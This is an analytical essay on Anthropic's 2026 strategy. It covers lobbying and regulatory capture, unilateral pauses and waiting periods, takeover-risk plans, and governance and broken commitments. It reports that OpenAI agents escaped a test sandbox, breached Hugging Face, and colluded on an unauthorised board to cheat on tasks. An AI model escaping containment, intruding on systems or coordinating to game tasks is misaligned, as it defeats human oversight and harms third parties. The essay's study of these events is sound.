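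Frontier status helped Anthropic get a draft bill in front of legislators, but the draft had not changed the law. Whether it would reduce risk depends on what it replaced. Even a weak bill with mandatory testing would be an improvement if Congress would otherwise have done nothing, but if it displaced the stronger bill, Anthropic's influence would have made the public less safe. Critics were the first to change a decision, when they got Anthropic to promise a revision. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation that go well beyond testing, including permanent outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

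### Regulatory capture

Critics see the bill as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026) made the same charge against Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published a month before the leak. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. He objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. A rule requiring every developer to run the tests Anthropic already runs, for instance, would burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

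Karpf is especially sceptical of inspectors a company invites in. He argues that bank supervision works because the law requires it and backs it with large fines. Evaluators at an AI company will either be paid by people invested in its success or earn much less than the staff around them and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The comparison applies at least as well to the auditors the accord's signatories must hire by the end of December.

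Anthropic can reply that its public proposals would restrict it too. Under the June plan, the government could block the release of Claude. The plan's mandatory testing and government power over releases are also inconsistent with Karpf's claim that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. A rule can be good even if its author gains from it. If Anthropic already runs a useful test, requiring its rivals to run it too makes the public safer. Legislators also need technical advice, and excluding Anthropic would leave them with advice from companies that want fewer rules.

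That last point is somewhat persuasive, because Anthropic's opponents won industry's clearest victories of 2026: a weaker June order and an accord that lets companies choose their own auditors.

The reply is less convincing for the leaked bill, because the public could not see what Anthropic was asking for until somebody gave the bill to Politico. Karpf's remedy would avoid part of the problem. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do far more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. This remedy uses existing law, so no lab has to write it, but such law works mostly after the harm has happened. Legislators would still need rules that apply before release to address irreversible dangers. They could use Anthropic's evidence about those dangers and restore the government-inspected evaluators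 and lower threshold from its June proposal. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to support a stronger bill than the one it had circulated in private.

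## Slowing down or holding back during the critical period

A law could slow every developer in a country at once. Without one, a safety-focused lab that wants more time for safety work can slow only itself, and the size of its lead over other developers limits how much good that does.

### How a lab spends a lead

Suppose a lab's nearest rival would need four months to match its current models. The lab stops developing its next model for three months and moves its researchers, computers and AI agents to safety work, such as finding out why its models misbehave and making them harder to steal. When it resumes, it is still a month ahead, and the next advance in capabilities comes three months later than it would have.

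If the same lab stops for ten months, its rival catches up after four and makes the next advance, so the frontier moves only four months late. A lab that has a lead of L months and pauses alone for P months delays the frontier by L or P, whichever is smaller.

This limit assumes that rivals keep the same pace. They may speed up when they see a chance to take the lead, which would shorten the delay. Or they may slow down, since part of their progress comes from copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped gives them less to copy.

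A lab can also finish a model and withhold it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This keeps the model away from criminals, but it doesn't slow the frontier if the lab goes on using the model to build the next one. A waiting period instead lets the lab sell the new model immediately but bars it from using the model to build successors for a set time.

### Greenblatt's plans

The time available for safety work also depends on how many powerful people want it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations, ordered by political will, and what people worried about AI should do in each.

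| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead for safety work | 1–3 years |
| C | A leading company, by spending its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little beyond what the race allows |
| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of |

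Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but few people have put numbers on the question.

In Plan C, a safety-focused lab at the frontier holds back. Even its longest lead would give it only about a thirteenth of the time available in Plan A, so it would have to aim for a quick and possibly makeshift handover, in which AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where a company's leaders and staff matter most. A lab that also helped persuade governments to adopt Plan A or B would gain far more time than its own lead could provide.

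### Leads in late 2026

Amodei estimated that the leading American developers were usually within a few months of each other, and that they usually led China's models by no more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in July that models anyone can download were commonly estimated to be three to six months behind.

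A company that paused alone could therefore delay the frontier by a few months at most. If every American company paused, they could delay it by no more than their lead over China.

Leads also get shorter as the field speeds up. A rival that would have needed four months to reach the leader's current position will need only two if AI doubles the speed of its research. The leader can avoid this only if its better models speed up its own research more than AI speeds up the rival's. But a shorter lead may still allow as much safety work, because AI agents can speed that up too.

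### Anthropic's June statement

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It did not offer to stop alone. It said that any lab could do that immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped, and it expected to join such a pause. But it warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that anyone who secretly carried on could take the lead. It also pointed out that governments took decades to build inspection systems for other technologies, including nuclear missiles. The participants would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would judge.

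The Future of Life Institute, in its *Statement* (2026), responded that it had called for a pause in a March 2023 open letter, which Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had signed, and that the companies had not paused.

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is strongest against a long pause. A lab with a four-month lead that pauses for six weeks is still ahead when it resumes. Anthropic would try something similar in November.

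### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The next month, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents while testing them in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrigo reports that no employee had directed the attack and that OpenAI didn't notice it for several days.

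*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) dates the episode to 8 to 20 July. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents during that time, of which 1,196 found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating on their tasks. Greenblatt and two METR researchers investigated independently, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the hack on the board.

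OpenAI missed a chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the test continue. A brief pause then would have barely reduced anyone's lead.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so withholding a model from the public would not have prevented the intrusion. A lab that wants to reduce this kind of danger by holding back has to restrict what it does with models internally, which outsiders can't easily see.

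### The September proposal

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of powerful AI with the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the models were good enough to learn from. An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

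His essay of 12 September proposed pacing in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, who could verify any promise to slow down. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

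ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thought going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

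Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon that the industry needed to pace the frontier. In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

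None of them said how much they would slow down or when. Altman, quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), gave the clearest explanation. He said progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures have significant costs. By that definition, a company could describe almost any safety work as pacing. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether.

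David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. He also warned, as others did, that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. The companies would find it hard to satisfy both complaints, but the dare was a fair test of how much they would do on their own.

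### Antitrust law

Competitors who jointly agree to improve their products more slowly may break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its safety work.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent paid subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue the companies agreed to slow down, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,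 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The Trump administration was also unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect a leading position from competitors.

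The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing on a maximum speed, and only an agreement on speed would let labs slow down by more than their leads allow. The lawsuit makes such an agreement riskier, while a lab that slows down on its own has little to fear from antitrust law. Antitrust law therefore encourages the kind of slowdown that gains the least time, unless the government orders a larger one.

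Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a sandbox. Evidently, a commercial developer will pause without a coordinated agreement when its own systems fail badly enough. A safety-focused lab would have to do better and stop before such a failure.

### The steps of November

Amodei announced in his second essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to make the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in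 new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. He offered this as a way to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human involvement.

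Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them report how it used its computers in November and December.

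### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports delays to two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

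| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay does far less, putting off dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this slightly.

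The table's figures are medians from wide ranges and rest on generous assumptions. The calculation for the longer waiting period assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. The 14-day calculation assumes that the policy lasts throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier, so the policy's actual effect will probably be smaller.

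A simple example shows why a waiting period causes less delay per model than its length suggests. Suppose building the next model would take four months with the old model's help, and the new model makes research twice as fast. A lab that uses the new model immediately needs two months. A lab that must first wait two months does half of the work in that time and the other half in one more month, so it needs three. The two-month wait has cost one month. In general, if the new model makes research m times as fast, a wait of d months delays the next model by

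d × (1 − 1/m)

provided the lab doesn't finish the work before the wait ends. If the new model makes research only 10 per cent faster, a two-month wait costs less than a week. The rule therefore has most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when people most need the time. The delays also add up over successive models, which helps explain why the later milestone moves further.

Postponing pretraining does little to slow progress because the rest of the research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods, run other experiments on the computers this frees up, and start the delayed run with a better design.

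Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay would be a large sacrifice if it slowed Anthropic by close to six weeks, but Lifland's estimate suggests that it did not. If it sets capabilities back by only a few days, it uses up only a few days of the company's lead. The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives Anthropic six more weeks to prepare its defences before there is a model to steal.

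All these estimates also depend on what rivals do. If only Anthropic observes a waiting period, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over rivals. That limit hardly matters for a two-week wait but would for one of several months, which is why a 90-day rule makes more sense as a law than as one company's policy.

### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that AI development should slow down but disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he mentions international coordination sparingly in his second essay. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

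If Lifland is right, a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough, because the American lead over China is far too short. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever the US offered, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US tried to slow China down.

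Amodei's own figures also suggest that a domestic slowdown would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. He estimates that the lead over China is generally no more than 6–12 months. In September he acknowledged that democracies could not slow down by more than their lead without letting projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. To get a second year, or in most cases even a full first year, the US would have to lengthen its lead or reach a deal with China.

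Amodei wants to do both. He supports strict export controls on AI chips and has welcomed an incident-reporting hotline between the US and China. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But export controls could make a deal harder to reach, since China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to keep it behind.

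The main objection to pausing before a deal is that the US would use up its lead while diplomats talked. If the lead is nine months and talks fail after six, American developers would resume with only three months left. The six months would not be wasted if developers used them for safety research, and a slowdown at home would have used up the same lead anyway. The real disadvantage is that developers would use the time early, on weaker models, instead of saving it for the most dangerous ones.

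Amodei and Lifland also differ on method. Amodei would let the government block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities. Lifland supports that power but thinks officials would face contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can check computing power, or a number of days, without first deciding whether a model is dangerous.

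### The case for and against pausing alone

A lab could go further than delaying one training run and stop development until it was satisfied that its next model would be safe, even if others overtook it. This would end its contribution to the race. It could devote all its resources to safety and offer the results to whichever lab was in front. Stopping would also give governments strong evidence that the danger was real, since few companies would give up so much for publicity.

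The argument against slowing down is that the new leader might be less careful and might ignore the safety work. In a hypothetical example from a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance would fall by 20 percentage points.

That calculation leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to stop. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, and let p be the probability that Anthropic's pause brings one about. Pausing is better if

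0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8

which requires p to be more than two-thirds. In September, a public appeal and a serious accident together produced endorsements but no agreed slowdown, so two-thirds looks much too high. But the result depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If its chance of success were 65 per cent instead of 80, a probability of one in six would be enough.

None of this counts against a pause shorter than the lab's lead, because the lab stays in front. It does lose revenue and have less of a lead left for later, so it has to choose when to use that time.

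### When the window closes

A lab can wait too long to use its lead for safety work. Later models are better subjects for safety research and can do more of it themselves, so a month of safety work should achieve more near the end of the critical period than at the beginning. This is a reason to save the lead, but the lab may lose it before then, and a model may become dangerous sooner than anyone expects, as OpenAI's unreleased model did.

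Governments may also take the decision away from the lab. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes what Anthropic would have to do for AI to go well. Bowman expected that by the time models were broadly superhuman, governments and other important organisations would be so involved that Anthropic would rarely need to make major decisions by itself. In most cases, it would already have made its most important decisions.

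If he is right, a lab will lose its power to hold back before the most capable models arrive. It might not have that power for long, since Bowman thought that AI able to replace human researchers could lead to substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years. A lab that planned to save its whole lead for the final step might find officials deciding whether to hold back, perhaps with a rival's advice.

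The NSA's request in December that Anthropic and OpenAI pause their cryptography research was an early sign of such involvement. But in most other areas the companies still decided for themselves. The White House accord was voluntary, and no law required a waiting period. Anthropic could therefore still hold back in December 2026, though by Amodei's account its lead over American rivals was rarely more than a few months.

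The lab's earlier position can still have value once the government gets involved. If Congress adopted a 90-day waiting period partly because Anthropic had tried a shorter one, the company would have helped slow its rivals as well as itself. But if officials took control to beat China, they might forbid a pause that the lab would have chosen. A lab that expects this has reason to use some of its lead to slow down earlier, while it can still choose to.

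## Whether the company would use its influence when the time came

A lab that is able to hold back may never do so. In the earlier example of a lab that could quit on bad news, the option lost three-quarters of its value if the lab would quit only one time in four. Whether a lab holds back depends on its leaders, board, staff and investors, most of whom lose money if it does.

The people who would have to act may not recognise the moment. OpenAI failed to in May 2026, when it saw models escaping their sandbox and let the test continue. They may also see the danger but keep putting off a response, or those who want to act may lose to those who don't. Because the lab has to get through all three steps, its overall chance of acting can be poor even if its chance at each step is moderate. If it has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the moment, a 50 per cent chance of then deciding to act instead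 of waiting, and a 70 per cent chance that the decision stands, it will act about one time in four.

### Why waiting renews itself

Suppose a lab could do 10 units of good by using its influence today. Each year it waits, the good it could do grows by 30 per cent, but it also has a 10 per cent chance of losing its influence altogether. The expected value of waiting a year is 10 × 1.3 × 0.9 = 11.7 units, so the lab should wait. The same calculation favours waiting every year after that, so a lab that follows it never uses its influence and does none of that good.

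The philosopher John Pollock described this trap in 1983 using the example of a bottle of wine that improves forever. Its immortal owner always does better by waiting another day, and so never drinks it.

A lab that waits exactly five years and then acts can expect 21.9 units, more than twice what it would get by acting immediately. It is a mistake, though, to decide afresh each year whether to act, without any date or condition that ends the wait. Real influence can't grow forever, but a lab may learn that its influence has peaked only after it has started to decline.

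People at a frontier lab can always say that a more important moment is still ahead. In 2023 it was the arrival of systems near human level, and in 2026 it was AI that builds its own successors. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. The pause would move later as Anthropic became more confident that it could control more capable AI. CA23 also expects that Anthropic's lead would by then be less than a month.

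### Officials who stay to keep their influence

The economist Albert Hirschman studied people in this position in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Leaders listen more to members who might leave.

But leaving does not protect people from every harm. An official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war. Hirschman argued that such people stay on to prevent something worse, and that this reason gets stronger as the organisation deteriorates, so they can find it hardest to leave when it is doing the most damage.

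One of his examples was the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy there, wrote in 1968 that officials kept quiet on one issue to be effective on the next, and called this "the effectiveness trap". The administration also gave its doubters a recognised role as dissenters. This eased their consciences, but it made their objections so predictable that colleagues could discount them in advance.

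Hirschman thought that where a powerful state could do catastrophic harm, it might be useful for some of its more enlightened officials to lack the courage to resign, because they would still be inside when the worst crisis came. The argument for keeping a safety-focused lab at the frontier is very similar. It works only if people who have given way for years stand firm in the crisis.

A lab can lose influence in the same way its employees can. If it would never risk its place at the frontier, rivals and officials can discount its warnings, as Johnson's aides discounted the dissenters. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this remark. A company that believed it literally could never justify a pause that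 let a rival overtake it. Amodei has since conceded that the comment could have been handled better, and he wrote in November that a lab behind the leader still has some influence.

### The Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

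Rotblat recalled in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, how his colleagues explained their decision to stay. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Others were willing to wait longer, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once there was peace. Each of these reasons moved the time for objecting to a later date, although the original reason for building the bomb had gone. (Some also feared for their careers.)

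Other scientists objected before the bomb was used. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on condition that he could tell senior officials his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan, proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land instead, and warned of a nuclear arms race. Within days, a panel of four leading project scientists told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

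Franck recognised the moment and acted on it, but he had secured in advance only a right to be heard. A company that owns its models has more power than he did, at least until a government takes over its most important decisions. The scientists' standing proved valuable later, when many of them lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Influence that comes too late for one decision may still shape the next, unless the first causes an irreversible catastrophe.

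### OpenAI's promise and its board

OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. OpenAI has never acted on that promise, even in the months when Anthropic had the highest-ranked model and Altman was endorsing Amodei's safety proposals.

Before keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival was careful enough, shared its values and was near enough to AGI. It would lose its business by answering yes to all three, so it has a strong reason to doubt at least one. The Charter offers better-than-even odds of success within two years only as an example of a trigger and leaves the details to later agreements, so the promise could lapse without anyone openly breaking it.

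The events of November 2023 tested the formal power of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

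The staff made very effective use of Hirschman's threat of exit, but against the directors charged with protecting the mission. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the company running without employees. The case is weaker evidence about a safety pause, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Directors who could point to a specific danger might have kept the support of more staff. The four directors gave employees little explanation, which made it easy for Altman's supporters to spread their own account.

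### What Anthropic has promised about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a promise to pause training under certain conditions. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rival on the verge of a dangerous breakthrough.

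The core of the promise survived several revisions. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up this commitment in Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund call that version the policy's most significant update yet.

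Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. It argues that if one developer paused and the rest did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose.

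Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

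A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can mean doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

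Even so, neither promise to delay is likely to apply. The first requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which Anthropic cannot have when OpenAI and Google are usually only months behind. The second requires every competitor to be careful, so one careless competitor cancels it. The promises would bind Anthropic in unusually safe circumstances, when it is far ahead or everyone else is careful, but not in the close race that makes a critical period dangerous.

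Anthropic also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this does not commit it to pausing. A conditional promise that a company keeps may be worth more than an absolute one that it abandons under pressure, and the old policy would have made Anthropic lose its lead without stopping its rivals. But the early promise also helped persuade people to trust the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now trust no lab's safety promises.

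### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to prepare for a conflict between safety and profit by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Because the board appoints and oversees the chief executive, a determined Trust could in principle, through the directors it elects, make the company change course if it kept racing.

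*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one of its four seats empty. The other three directors included Dario Amodei, who breaks ties as chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. While the seat was empty, the Trust's three directors could not outvote the rest of the board.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, confirms that the Trust may elect and remove a majority of the board. It also describes a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch had warned earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule it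 and that Anthropic had not published the details. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

These rules prevent outside shareholders from forcing the founders to abandon a pause, but they would also make it hard for the Trust to impose one on founders and staff who opposed it. OpenAI's directors faced an informal version of this problem in 2023. Anthropic's staff might react differently, since many joined because of its safety record, but they also own shares that a long pause could make much less valuable.

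The Trust can exercise one of its powers simply by withholding approval. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve its risk report. Withholding that approval is easier than enforcing an order to stop. The trustees can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

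### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Google invested about $10 billion and the chipmaker Broadcom about $1 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing equipment or services, so they gain when it trains larger models, and Google is also a direct rival. Most such partners hold non-voting shares, but they can still influence Anthropic as suppliers.

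The money should make a pause more affordable. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. This would give them a legal defence if they gave up profits for safety.

In other ways the listing makes a pause harder. Employees can now see each day how a decision affects the value of their shares, and new investors paid a price that assumed rapid growth. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was describing a potential $30 trillion market while Amodei called for slower development. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Shareholders who bought on that basis could reasonably object if the company paused for a year.

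So far the listing has not prevented Anthropic from making small sacrifices. Less than two weeks after the listing, the company announced its November delays, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Kept and broken promises

Critics have compiled long lists of commitments that they think Anthropic broke or quietly weakened. Amodei replied to one of them in October with his own list of decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. Readers can check some entries on both sides against documents.

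| Promise or decision | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan finances to support a pause (2023) | Dropped | Missing from later versions; Anthropic's list of changes never mentions it |
| Define the next level of dangerous capability before training models at the current level (2023) | Dropped | Anthropic acknowledged it in March 2025; critics date the removal to October 2024 |
| Protect models against theft by insiders | Narrowed in May 2025, about a week before the safeguards first applied | Anthropic acknowledged and explained the change |
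| Withhold Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Held back for four months, by Amodei's account | Anthropic announced the restriction in April |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms (2026) | Maintained, despite the loss of government business | Court rulings |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around its biological weapons filters by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 | Anthropic's own assessment |

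Anthropic defended relaxing the insider rule by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was users getting around its filters. That may be right, but relaxing a standard days before having to meet it gives people reason to expect the same again. The early understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier is harder to judge, because the evidence is mostly private conversations. The company also used severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it, and abandoned them in 2024 after a critic exposed the practice. Its scaling policy now forbids agreements that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns.

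Amodei's decisions were sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that they included turning away companies under Chinese control, supporting SB 53, applying strict filters against biological weapons and giving 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were sacrifices, but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons. For instance, officials may have wanted Mythos held back.

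Amodei partly conceded three of Calvin's nine criticisms. One was about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later withdrew that position. Amodei dismissed four other criticisms, including one about Anthropic's huge computing deals, as complaints about ordinary business, and he defended the weaker scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

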